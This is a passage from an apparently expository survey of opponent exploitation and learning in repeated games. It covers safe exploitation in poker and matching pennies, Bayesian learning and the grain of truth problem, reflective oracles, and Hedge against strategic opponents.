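In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) assume an even less informed exploiter, who does not know the payoffs and never finds out who won a round. The exploiter sees only the opponent's moves, and knows what kind of rule she follows but not how she breaks ties. The games are symmetric, and each round ends in a win, a tie or a loss. Every move beats at least one other and loses to at least one other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

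The simplest target always plays whatever beats the exploiter's last move. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter can play each throw once and learn what beats what from the target's replies. By then the target's next throw is predictable, and the exploiter wins every round after the fourth. Another target follows the gambler's fallacy and tries to beat whichever throw the exploiter has used least. After eight rounds of preparation, the exploiter can stop using scissors. The target then keeps throwing rock to beat the overdue scissors, and the exploiter wins every round with paper. A third target repeats a throw that won and changes one that did not, much like the people whom Oh and Loewenstein observed. The exploiter can beat this target in all but 13 rounds, however long the match.

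Blum and Dutz also consider a target who uses fictitious play without starting counts, always choosing the move that would have done best against the exploiter's whole history. The exploiter plays the first throw once, the second three times and the third nine times, so that each throw comes to dominate the history and the target reveals what beats it. With one extra round, this takes 14 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. After that, the exploiter estimates the payoffs from the target's choices and uses those estimates to forecast the next choice. Further mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the length of the match, so their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero.

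This kind of exploiter cannot exploit every fixed rule. A target who always makes the same move is predictable but never reveals what beats that move. The exploiter may also fail to distinguish two rules. A target who plays the best reply to the last throw in ordinary rock-paper-scissors behaves exactly like one who plays the worst reply in a game with wins and losses reversed, and the throw that beats one loses to the other. Both obstacles arise because the exploiter doesn't know the payoffs, so neither would protect a player against an opponent who did.

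### Trusting the model only part of the time

A player who wants to exploit her opponent without becoming easy to exploit has to allow for errors in her model of the opponent. Ganzfried and Sun list several sources of error. The opponent may improve, adapt to her, or set a trap, for example by playing very cautiously at first and turning aggressive once she starts to exploit the caution. Her sample may be small and noisy. Or the opponent's strategy may be fixed, but her prior assumptions may fit it badly.

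In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured how much a player can lose through such errors. They recorded seven programs that played a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker, usually for 5 million hands each, and counted how often each program took each action in each type of situation. They then computed an approximate best response to these frequencies and played it against all seven programs. They reported results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

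The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to every other program by 305 or more. A60 lost by 93 to a program close to equilibrium, yet it beat every best response that the researchers had trained on a different program. Even a small difference between model and opponent mattered. Two of the programs came from the same equilibrium algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to the first won 106 from it, while the best response to the second won only 75 from the first. Ganzfried and Sun's bound on the loss from small errors is reassuring in matching pennies but gives little protection in poker, where a strategy has to specify a move for a huge number of situations.

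Johanson and colleagues propose a compromise, the restricted Nash response. The player imagines an opponent who follows her model of the opponent's play with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts her most. She then computes an equilibrium of this modified game and plays her part in it. At p = 1 she plays a full best response to the model, and as p approaches 0 she approaches an ordinary equilibrium strategy. In their example, the opponent is a new version of a program, and a player who expects it to play like the old version in three quarters of the hands can set p at 0.75.

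Matching pennies is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the player's model predicts 70% heads, and let x again be the probability that she shows heads. If the opponent follows the model, her expected payoff is 0.4(1 − 2x). If the opponent is free to respond as harmfully as possible, it is −|2x − 1|. She has no reason to favour heads, so assume that x is at most one half. Her overall expected payoff is then

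0.4p(1 − 2x) − (1 − p)(1 − 2x) = (1.4p − 1)(1 − 2x).

If 1.4p is less than 1, she should make the second factor zero by playing the even mix, x = 1/2. If 1.4p is greater than 1, she should make that factor as large as possible by always showing tails. The threshold is p = 1/1.4 = 5/7, or about 71%. It is higher if the predicted bias is smaller, rising to 5/6 for a prediction of 60% heads. Even if the model predicts heads every time, p must exceed one half for always showing tails to be better than the even mix.

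By always showing tails, she is in effect betting 1 penny to gain 0.4. She needs to win that bet five times in seven, or about 71% of the time, to break even. If she thinks her model has only a 60% chance of being right, she should ignore the 70% bias it predicts, even though she may feel that she is wasting good information.

Her decision flips from one extreme to the other at 5/7 because matching pennies has so few strategies. In poker, the restricted Nash response changes gradually as p rises. Johanson and colleagues found that a strategy slightly short of a full best response was much less exploitable and won only a little less from its target. They also proved that, for any p above 0, no strategy with the same worst case does better against the model. For the results below, they chose p so that each strategy had an exploitability of about 100. The averages are over the seven programs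 and the near-equilibrium one.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −129 |
| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | −17 | 582 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 36 | 93 | 56 |

The restricted responses won much less from the opponents they were designed to exploit, especially A60, but no longer lost heavily to the others. On average, three of the seven did slightly worse than the near-equilibrium strategy, which used no opponent model. A fairer test of adaptation used two programs from a poker competition that the researchers had not modelled. A player that learned during the match which of four restricted responses to use won more from these two programs than the near-equilibrium strategy did, but the same method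 with four full best responses did poorly.

Ganzfried and Sun think the restricted Nash response can be too cautious, because it assumes the opponent plays a perfect counter-strategy whenever the model fails. If the player is fairly confident in her model, they would rather consider how she would do against opponents who differ slightly from it. This seems reasonable for an opponent who makes honest mistakes, but one who can predict her might realistically play a perfect counter-strategy.

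The player cannot entirely avoid trading profit against safety. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) calculate the exact trade-off in matching pennies in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*. A strategy's shortfall is the difference between its payoff and the most the player could have won had she known the opponent's probabilities. If she always follows her belief about the opponent, the largest shortfall is 0 when the belief is right and 2 when it is wrong. If she always tosses a coin, both are 1. If she follows her belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses the coin, they are 1 − λ and 1 + λ. These always add up to 2, and they prove that no strategy has a lower total, so every reduction in the first shortfall increases the second by at least as much.

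### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The restricted Nash response requires the player to put a number on her trust in the model, but the methods Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) developed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* do not. They had conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, which in a zero-sum game equals the security value, but they later disproved this. Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe the central idea in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Some of the opponent's mistakes, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, give the player more than the value of the game even while she plays an equilibrium strategy. She keeps a running total of these gifts and deviates from equilibrium only as far as the total would cover her worst possible loss.

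Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. The only equilibrium strategy is to play each throw a third of the time, and rock, paper and scissors all do equally well against it. The running total therefore stays at zero, and any departure from the even mix risks a loss that the total doesn't cover. This is true even if the opponent has thrown rock a thousand times in a row. Ganzfried and Sun use that case to argue for throwing more paper, and most people would agree, but a player who insists on complete safety cannot do so. Matching pennies has no gifts either, since heads and tails earn the opponent the same against a fair coin.

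Now suppose the opponent has a fourth option, to pass, which loses 1 to every throw. Passing is a dominated move, meaning the opponent always has a better one. The player's even mix is still an equilibrium strategy, but it now earns her 1 whenever the opponent passes. After one pass her total is 1, which is the most she can lose on a single predictable throw. If she thinks the opponent favours rock, she can safely throw paper in the next round. If the opponent throws scissors, she loses 1, her total returns to zero, and she goes back to the even mix. If the opponent throws rock, she wins 1 and her total rises to 2.

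Lucky wins do not count towards the total. If her random throw beats the opponent's rock, she wins 1, but the even mix has an expected payoff of 0 against rock, so the opponent has given her nothing. If she staked her lucky winnings on predictable throws, an opponent who foresaw this could push her overall expected payoff below the value of the game. The method also leaves the opponent little to gain from setting traps, because an opponent who passes to tempt her gives up 1 and can win back at most 1.

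A player who finds this too strict can take a small extra risk. In an earlier method by McCracken and Bowling, which Jeary and Turrini also describe, the player adds a shrinking allowance to her total each round, for example 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. These allowances add up to only about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. She can then exploit an opponent who keeps playing rock in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and her possible loss per round tends to zero as the match goes on. However, she is not guaranteed the value of the game in a match of fixed length.

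In large games, the player usually can't compute an exact equilibrium. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game, which leaves some weaknesses. Jeary and Turrini therefore count gifts relative to the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy instead of the value of the game. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, similarly argue that the traditional standard of safety is too strict, because strategies in complex games may be exploitable even when the player isn't trying to exploit anyone.

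*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a fixed limit instead of a running total. Every strategy the player uses, including those she tries only to gather information, must have a worst-case expected payoff within a set amount of her starting strategy's. If that amount were 0.1 in matching pennies, she could show heads between 45% and 55% of the time. Against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, the best strategy within this limit would earn her only 0.04 a round. The limit does not tighten after losses, as a running total of gifts would, so she could lose 100 pennies on average over a thousand rounds if her model were wrong throughout.

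All of these limits, like the security value, assume that the opponent cannot foresee the player's random choices. If the opponent could, the player would have no safe strategy to return to after using up her gifts.

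## Bayesian beliefs about an opponent who also learns

The fixed-distribution model assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the player's moves. A player can drop this assumption by also considering opponents who copy her, alternate between moves, punish her or learn from her. She must then assign initial probabilities to many more possibilities, before the first round has given her any evidence about which is true. In 1982 the journal *Management Science* published a dispute over where such probabilities should come from.

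### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat a probability as a person's own degree of belief. On this view, a player handles a game like any other decision under uncertainty. She uses what she knows about her opponent to form probabilities for his moves, then picks the move with the highest expected payoff. If she has heard that he likes heads, she may put heads at 70% and show tails. She need not ask what a perfectly rational opponent would do, since hers may not be one. Kadane and Larkey think that game theorists searching for solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium often overlook the difference between advising a player and describing how people play.

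John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this discards information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, their probabilities ought to reflect it. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the player who wants to mismatch thinks her opponent will show heads with 70% probability. She will show tails. A rational opponent who can follow her reasoning will then show tails for certain, so her 70% was wrong. Only a forecast of 50% avoids this contradiction. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality from each other.

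In matching pennies, a player who adopts Harsanyi's forecast of one half cannot exploit an opponent who favours heads, and she has no reason to toss a coin either. Kadane and Larkey's approach allows her to exploit the bias, but it also allows her to keep her 70% forecast against an opponent who has foreseen it. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a later paper in the same journal, describes the exchange as a dispute over whether game theory or decision theory is more useful for competitive decisions.

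In a repeated game, a player's initial probabilities might matter less, because experience could correct them. Whether experience corrects them depends on what the player has beliefs about.

### Beliefs about whole strategies

A Bayesian player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies her opponent might follow throughout the repeated game. After each round, she raises the probability of the strategies that made the opponent's move likely and lowers the probability of the others.

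Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her opponent is tossing a fair coin and a 10% chance that he always shows what she showed last. He then matches her previous move in each of the next five rounds. A coin would do this with probability 1/32, so the odds of copying rise by a factor of 32, and she now puts copying at 78%. If she had only counted his moves, she might have recorded three heads and two tails and learned almost nothing about whether he was copying her.

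With beliefs of this kind, she can also predict how the opponent will respond to what she does now, and so plan ahead. She can't do this by counting, because counting is the special case in which every strategy in the prior ignores the history.

### The grain of truth

The number of possible strategies is uncountably infinite, so no prior can give every one of them a positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a player can learn to predict her opponent without such a prior. In their infinitely repeated game, each player knows her own payoffs, values later payoffs less than earlier ones, and plays a best response to her beliefs. Her belief contains a grain of truth if it gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategy her opponent is actually using. If this is true of both players, they eventually predict future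 play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. When an opponent randomises, an accurate prediction gives the right probability for each of her possible actions.

A small prior probability on the opponent's true strategy is enough, because each surprise increases it. Suppose his strategy is deterministic and the player's prior gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Whenever he makes a move to which she gave a probability of one half or less, she discards the belief she had placed on other moves, which is at least half of the total. The probability of his true strategy therefore at least doubles. A tenth doubling would take it above 1, so he can surprise her in this way at most nine times, however long they play. If they are playing matching pennies and she always picks the better move for the current round, she loses only when he surprises her, and so loses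 at most nine rounds.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players have a grain of truth. In this game, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to this belief is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. This response is one of the strategies the other player considers possible. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on, and either outcome is an equilibrium.

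The example fails if the players also consider tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the other's last move, because the best response is then no longer in the set. The theorem also needs an infinite horizon. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that in a long but finite game, Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium play.

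For any prior the player might hold, there is also an opponent who defeats it. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes an opponent who works out the player's forecast before each round and makes whichever move she considers less likely. In every round, she therefore gives the opponent's actual move a probability of at most one half. Such an opponent needs only her forecasting rule, which a predictor with a copy of her would have.

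### Two learners in matching pennies

In matching pennies, an ordinary rational opponent will do much the same thing simply because he wants to win, so the problem is worth worrying about even without malice.

Suppose both players of matching pennies are Bayesians who never randomise and always play the better move for the current round. Suppose also that each one's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning here that they give the other's actual strategy a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. By the argument about surprises, each can lose at most nine rounds. Since someone loses every round, the match can last no more than 18 rounds. If it goes on longer, at least one player gave the other's actual strategy a probability below 1 in 1,000. A smaller grain of truth raises the limit on the number of rounds, but the limit is still finite.

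*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) illustrates the difficulty with two players who are each certain that the other's moves are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and unsure only of the probabilities. With suitable priors, both end up using fictitious play, in which each move depends on the whole history. Neither player's moves are then independent draws, so each player is certain of something false about the other, and in effect assumes that only she learns.

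Suppose each player starts with a count of 1 for heads and 1.5 for tails. The player, who wants a mismatch, wins the first round. Her opponent wins the next two, she wins the next three, he wins the next four, and the winning streaks keep growing by one round. From round 92 to round 105 he shows heads 14 times in a row and beats her every time. During this streak, her estimate of the probability that he will show heads rises from 43% to just under 50%, so she keeps showing heads. Over the whole match both players show heads about half the time and win about half the rounds, so they would appear to be in equilibrium to someone who saw only the totals.

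Nachbar proved that the trouble is not specific to independent draws. Take the set of strategies that each player considers possible, and ask for three things:

- Whatever strategy from the set the opponent uses, the player learns to predict his moves.
- Each player has a best response that belongs to the set the other player considers possible.
- The sets are broad and even-handed. They do not leave out a strategy that is only a trivial variation on one they include, and they treat the two players alike.

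For a large class of games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs satisfy all three. The proof uses the fact that every deterministic strategy has what Nachbar calls an evil twin, another strategy that makes the winning reply to it in every round. If the player's strategy is a short computer program, its evil twin is the same program with a few lines added to turn each move into the reply that beats it. An even-handed set that includes one therefore includes the other. But if the player can learn to predict the evil twin, she will notice that her strategy loses to it every round and abandon that strategy. So no deterministic strategy in the set can be a best response to her beliefs.

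She cannot avoid this result by randomising. If a mixed strategy is a best response to her beliefs, then so is every deterministic strategy she might end up playing under it, and the proof has already ruled those out. Nachbar's later paper extends the result to players who randomise and accept nearly the best payoff.

Nachbar claims that caution and good reasoning alone cannot guarantee that two learners will predict each other. His result does not imply that they must fail, or even that they probably will, but they can succeed only if their beliefs are already coordinated to some extent before the first round. That coordination is a large part of what Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was supposed to explain.

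### When neither player knows what the other wants

Nachbar's theorem does not rule out that some unusual prior might do better. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found games in which no prior can do better.

In their example, two people play matching pennies every day, and depending on the result, one buys the other an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips. Each knows her own tastes but not the other's. If either player were certain to show a particular face and the other foresaw it, the other would respond with a definite move too, but for any pair of definite moves, one player would want to switch. So if both are to predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. A strictly rational player randomises only if her two moves have exactly equal expected payoffs. If she forecasts a 12.7% chance that the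 other player will show heads, for example, her tastes for the four prizes must make the payoffs equal at exactly that figure. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, so only finitely many forecasts are possible, while her tastes could take any value in a continuous range. The probability that her tastes make the payoffs exactly equal at one of those forecasts is therefore zero.

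This argument applies to players who look only one round ahead. Foster and Young extended it to players with any degree of patience. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. The theorem holds for any prior and any learning rule based on observed moves.

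The theorem depends on the payoffs staying fixed. In Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed strategies, private moods change the payoffs from round to round, so each player's moves keep looking random to the other. Foster and Young's players have the same payoffs in every round, and each could in principle learn whatever looks random about the other at first. The theorem also requires players to always choose the better move, however small its advantage. It doesn't cover a player who is willing to toss a coin when one move is better by a hundredth of a penny.

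### Learning only what a rational opponent would do

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks too much by requiring a player to be able to learn every strategy in the set, including ones that no sensible opponent would use. For example, suppose both players gain if their moves differ. If one player always shows heads, her evil twin also always shows heads, and neither ever gains. An opponent who cared about his own payoff would not do this. So Norman requires only that players can learn to predict the play that results when both respond well to their beliefs.

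With this weaker requirement, Bayesian learning can lead to equilibrium in many games where the players have common interests. This can happen even in Nachbar's example of independent draws. If two people trying to coordinate settle on a pair of moves that suits both, repeating the same move is a best response, and it is also a simple case of independent draws with a fixed probability.

Norman's reply does not help in matching pennies, where an opponent who always makes the winning move is doing what is best for him. Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius. He finds that the difficulty persists in games whose equilibria require players to mix all their moves, which fits Foster and Young's result. These are also the games in which a predictor can hurt a player most.

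### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about an opponent whose strategy is also in the set. Self-reference makes this difficult. If two programs must each compute what the other will do before acting, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.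 It has the same freedom in some cases where the program might never produce an output.

Allowing the oracle to answer at random when the probability is exactly p prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer would be false either way. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes at random half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

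Two players in matching pennies can use the oracle in the same way. The player asks whether her opponent's program is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows tails if yes and heads if no. The opponent asks the same about her program and matches the answer. If she were more likely to show heads, he would show heads for certain, and she would then show tails for certain, which is a contradiction. Assuming she is more likely to show tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both must therefore show heads exactly half the time, so both are indifferent and the oracle answers both at random. Expected utility alone does not determine which probabilities an indifferent player uses, but the oracle does, and these probabilities are the equilibrium mix.

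This lets a player hold a prior over every program that has access to the oracle. Her best response to that prior is itself one of these programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent with such a prior has a grain of truth even when it faces other Bayesian agents of equal power. The players may hold a wide variety of priors, as Kadane and Larkey wanted in the 1982 dispute, and each prior still allows that the opponent may be rational.

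The construction is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because it violates one of his conditions, that any set containing a mixed strategy also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks one of the moves the mixed one might make. To follow such a deterministic strategy, a program would have to detect when the oracle was answering at random and then settle the tie in a fixed way, but it cannot reliably distinguish a random yes from a definite one. Without the deterministic version, there is no evil twin to beat it. The construction is also consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, because that theorem assumes that payoffs come from a continuous range, and a program can compute almost none of the numbers in such a range.

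Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know the rules of the game. A Bayesian player in such a game can do badly even with a grain of truth. If she thinks a move might do permanent damage, she may always avoid it and never learn that it is harmless. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This makes her explore enough to learn. Wyeth and colleagues add the missing result for known repeated games, which is that ordinary Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this set of strategies approach equilibrium.

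No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one more and more closely, but it can never compute how close it has come. The players must also share the same oracle, which fixes in advance how everyone will randomise at ties. The oracle thus provides some of the coordination that Nachbar said must exist before play begins, but two strangers do not have such a device. The result shows that consistent beliefs of this kind are possible, but not how players could arrive at them.

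### Opponents simpler and more complex than the prior

Bayesian learning works best against opponents simpler than the learner. In *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), Patra, Sengupta and colleagues simulated a Bayesian player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Her opponent cooperates with probability p if she cooperated in the last round and with probability q if she defected. She starts by treating 121 possible pairs of p and q as equally likely, and updates her beliefs after every round of a 700-round match. In an example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, her beliefs were concentrated around the true values after 500 rounds.

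In the basic version, which the researchers call Bayesian tit for tat, she adopts the most probable p and q as her own. She does not use her beliefs to maximise her payoff. In direct play, Bayesian tit for tat earned less than its opponent when p + q was below 1 and more when it was above 1. A less cooperative version did better than its opponent over a much wider range. The researchers also tested whether a population of such players could resist invasion by reactive players. Being less cooperative than the opponent helped when the benefits of cooperation were modest, and being more generous helped when they were large.

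A player who knew p and q could do better than copy them. Suppose she loses 1 whenever she cooperates and gains 3 whenever her opponent does. By cooperating now, she raises the chance that he cooperates next time from 0.3 to 0.8, which is worth 1.5. She should therefore cooperate every round, which earns her 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 on average. If she copied his probabilities, both would cooperate 60% of the time and she would earn 1.2. If she only counted his moves, she would always defect, because defecting is better against any fixed frequency of cooperation, and she would earn 0.9.

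The simulated player learns because her opponent belongs to the family of strategies she considers possible. When two such Bayesian players meet, neither has a fixed p and q, and as Patra and colleagues point out, there is no true belief for either to learn.

Against an opponent outside her prior, a Bayesian player's forecasts will still be nearly as good as those of any single hypothesis in the prior, but this guarantees little about her payoff. Suppose she plays 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, losing a penny whenever the faces match, against a predictor who matches her every time. Her prior gives a probability of 1/10 to the opponent being a fair coin, so the probability it gives to the predictor's whole sequence of moves is at least a tenth of what a fair coin would give. She always plays the face she thinks the predictor is less likely to show, so she considered each of the predictor's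 actual moves no more likely than the alternative. If she expects to win an amount e in some round and loses, her forecast gave the actual move a probability of (1 − e)/2, which is 1 − e times what the coin gave it. The product of these factors over all rounds is at least 1/10, so nearly all her forecasts must be close to one half. Her expected winnings over the whole match therefore add up to at most ln 10, or about 2.3 pennies, but she actually loses 1,000.

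By her own estimate, tossing a real coin in every round would have cost her at most 2.3 pennies, and it would have brought her average result to 0 if the predictor could not foresee the tosses. But her beliefs gave her no reason to do this, because in almost every round she expected one face to do very slightly better. Nachbar traces the underlying problem to the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that if a Bayesian considers a broad enough range of processes, her own forecasting rule is more complicated than any of them. She can learn about opponents simpler than herself, but an opponent who models her has to be at least as complicated as she is.

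She could also stop relying on a single prior. The players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* each hold a hypothesis about the opponent, test it against his recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. They play replies that are nearly the best. A player who tests hypotheses this way could drop a mistaken view of her opponent, whereas a strict Bayesian can only shift probability among the views she started with.

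That restriction matters most against Omega. Under every strategy in these priors, the opponent's next move depends only on the history of play, so given that history, his move is independent of hers. An opponent who foresees her actual choice follows none of these strategies. If her prior gives such an opponent zero probability, she will never raise it, however many rounds she loses.

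## Learning rules with a regret guarantee

A player who does not want to rely on prior beliefs about the opponent can use a learning rule with a regret guarantee. How much the guarantee helps her depends on the benchmark against which regret is measured and on what the opponent can predict.

### External regret and Hedge

External regret is the payoff the player would have received by repeating the best single move every round, with the opponent's actual moves held fixed, minus the payoff the player received. Suppose a player in matching pennies wins when the coins differ, and the opponent shows heads in 600 of 1,000 rounds. Always showing tails would have won a net 200 pennies, so a player who won a net 150 has an external regret of 50. Learning theorists call a rule "no-regret" if its expected regret per round shrinks to zero as the match gets longer, whatever moves the opponent makes.

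The best-known no-regret rule is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. Freund and Schapire generalised it from an earlier rule by Littlestone and Warmuth.

1. For each move i, keep a running total G_i of what it would have earned against the opponent's actual moves.
2. Give each move a weight of exp(ηG_i), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.
3. Choose a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

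In symbols, the probability of move i is

p_i = exp(ηG_i) / Σ_j exp(ηG_j).

*The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) gives √(8 ln 2/T) as a common choice of learning rate for two moves and T rounds. This suits payoffs with a range of 1. In matching pennies they run from −1 to 1, so the rate should be half as large, or about 0.037 for 1,000 rounds. The player starts by tossing a fair coin. If her opponent shows 60 heads and 40 tails in the first 100 rounds, always showing tails would have earned her 20 and always showing heads −20. She now shows tails with a probability of 82%, whereas fictitious play would show tails for certain.

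With N moves and payoffs that span a range of r, Hedge's expected external regret is at most

ln N/η + ηr²T/8.

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, which starts at N and ends no lower than the weight of the best move. In each round, the logarithm of the sum grows by at most η times the player's expected payoff plus η²r²/8. Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives the bound. The best learning rate makes the bound's two terms equal, which gives r√(T ln N/2), or about 37 pennies for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies.

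Hedge therefore wins at least 163 pennies on average against the opponent who shows 600 heads, whatever order the heads come in. If they are evenly spread, it wins about 179. The even mix would win nothing on average. Playing one of the two faces every round would always at least break even, so Hedge never loses more than 37 pennies on average, even to an opponent who knows the rule and its learning rate. The player gets most of the profit from a biased opponent without deciding in advance how far to trust a model of him.

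### Why the opponent must not foresee the draw

Hedge's guarantee depends on step 3. A player who always picked the move with the highest total would in effect be using fictitious play, and could lose all 1,000 rounds. One of the two faces would have a total of at least zero, so her regret would be at least 1,000. Okumura (2026) points out in *Robust Learning with Private Information* that UCB, a popular rule that always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, also lacks the guarantee because it is deterministic.

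The proof of the bound also averages over the player's draw while holding the opponent's move fixed, so it does not cover an opponent who foresees the draw. Omega would beat Hedge in all 1,000 rounds too. The totals for heads and tails would stay close together, so Hedge would keep tossing a nearly fair coin, and Omega would predict every toss correctly.

### What an opponent can still win in a zero-sum game

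An opponent who knows the rule but not the draws can win a little. In matching pennies, he can alternate between heads and tails. After he shows heads, Hedge plays tails with a probability of about 51.9%. He then shows tails, which wins him 0.037 of a penny on average and makes her totals equal again. Over 1,000 rounds he wins about 18.6 pennies, half of what the bound allows. He could win all 1,000 from a player using fictitious play. Over 100,000 rounds, with the learning rate adjusted to the length, he would win only about 186.

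Guo and Mu showed that in games where each player has two moves and neither move is dominated, the opponent's best play against Hedge is a repeating cycle, except in a small number of rounds at the end. In matching pennies the cycle is two rounds long, so the opponent cannot do better than alternating between heads and tails.

In practice, a learner's payoff records may contain errors. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, studied whether such errors make her harder to exploit when she uses one of a family of rules that includes Hedge, with a learning rate that falls over time. They measured the opponent's surplus, his winnings above the value of the game. Under their conditions, an opponent who repeats one fixed strategy earns at most a constant surplus, however long the match, but he can do better in two ways.

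The opponent can exploit either the way the player's probabilities move, as in the example of alternating, or the probabilities she settles on. In the version of matching pennies where the player wins 2 for showing heads against tails, her equilibrium strategy is to show heads 40% of the time. But if the opponent plays his own equilibrium strategy, her totals stay roughly equal, so Hedge keeps her near 50%. He could then reduce his average loss from 0.2 a round to 0 by always showing heads. She would soon adjust if he did this openly, but he can lean towards heads round after round, so slightly that the totals barely affect her probabilities.

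If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the round, either method can earn a surplus that grows with √T, as it would without errors. This holds for errors that average out to zero and have finite variance, whether they affect one round or accumulate. Errors help the player when they accumulate and the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/√t. They eventually outweigh the payoffs, and she shows one face almost all the time for long stretches. With a rate proportional to t^(−1/4), an opponent in matching pennies could win an amount of order T^(3/4) without the errors, but only √T with them. This opponent has to fix his whole sequence without seeing the errors, whereas one who watched her play could notice the long stretches and exploit them.

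### Beating a learner who has no regret

The bound on regret limits the opponent's winnings in a zero-sum game because he wins only what the learner loses. In other games he can gain without raising her regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan studied how much he can gain in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019).

The benchmark for the opponent's payoff is the Stackelberg value, the most he could earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner play a best response, with ties going his way. In a zero-sum game this is the value of the game. Under mild conditions, he can earn close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by playing that strategy every round, since she has to learn the best response. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, found that this can fail if he faces two learners at once, because they may settle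 into a pattern that suits them and not him.

The opponent can sometimes earn much more if the learner is mean-based. A mean-based learner rarely plays a move whose total so far is well below the best total. Hedge is mean-based, and so is EXP3, a version of Hedge for players who see only their own payoffs. The following game is from Deng and colleagues, with a payoff of 0.1 replacing their arbitrarily small amount. The opponent chooses the row, and his payoff comes first.

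| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants the outcome (Bottom, Right). But if he announces that he will play Bottom with probability above one half, she plays Middle and he gets −2. If the probability is one half or lower, no column earns him more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

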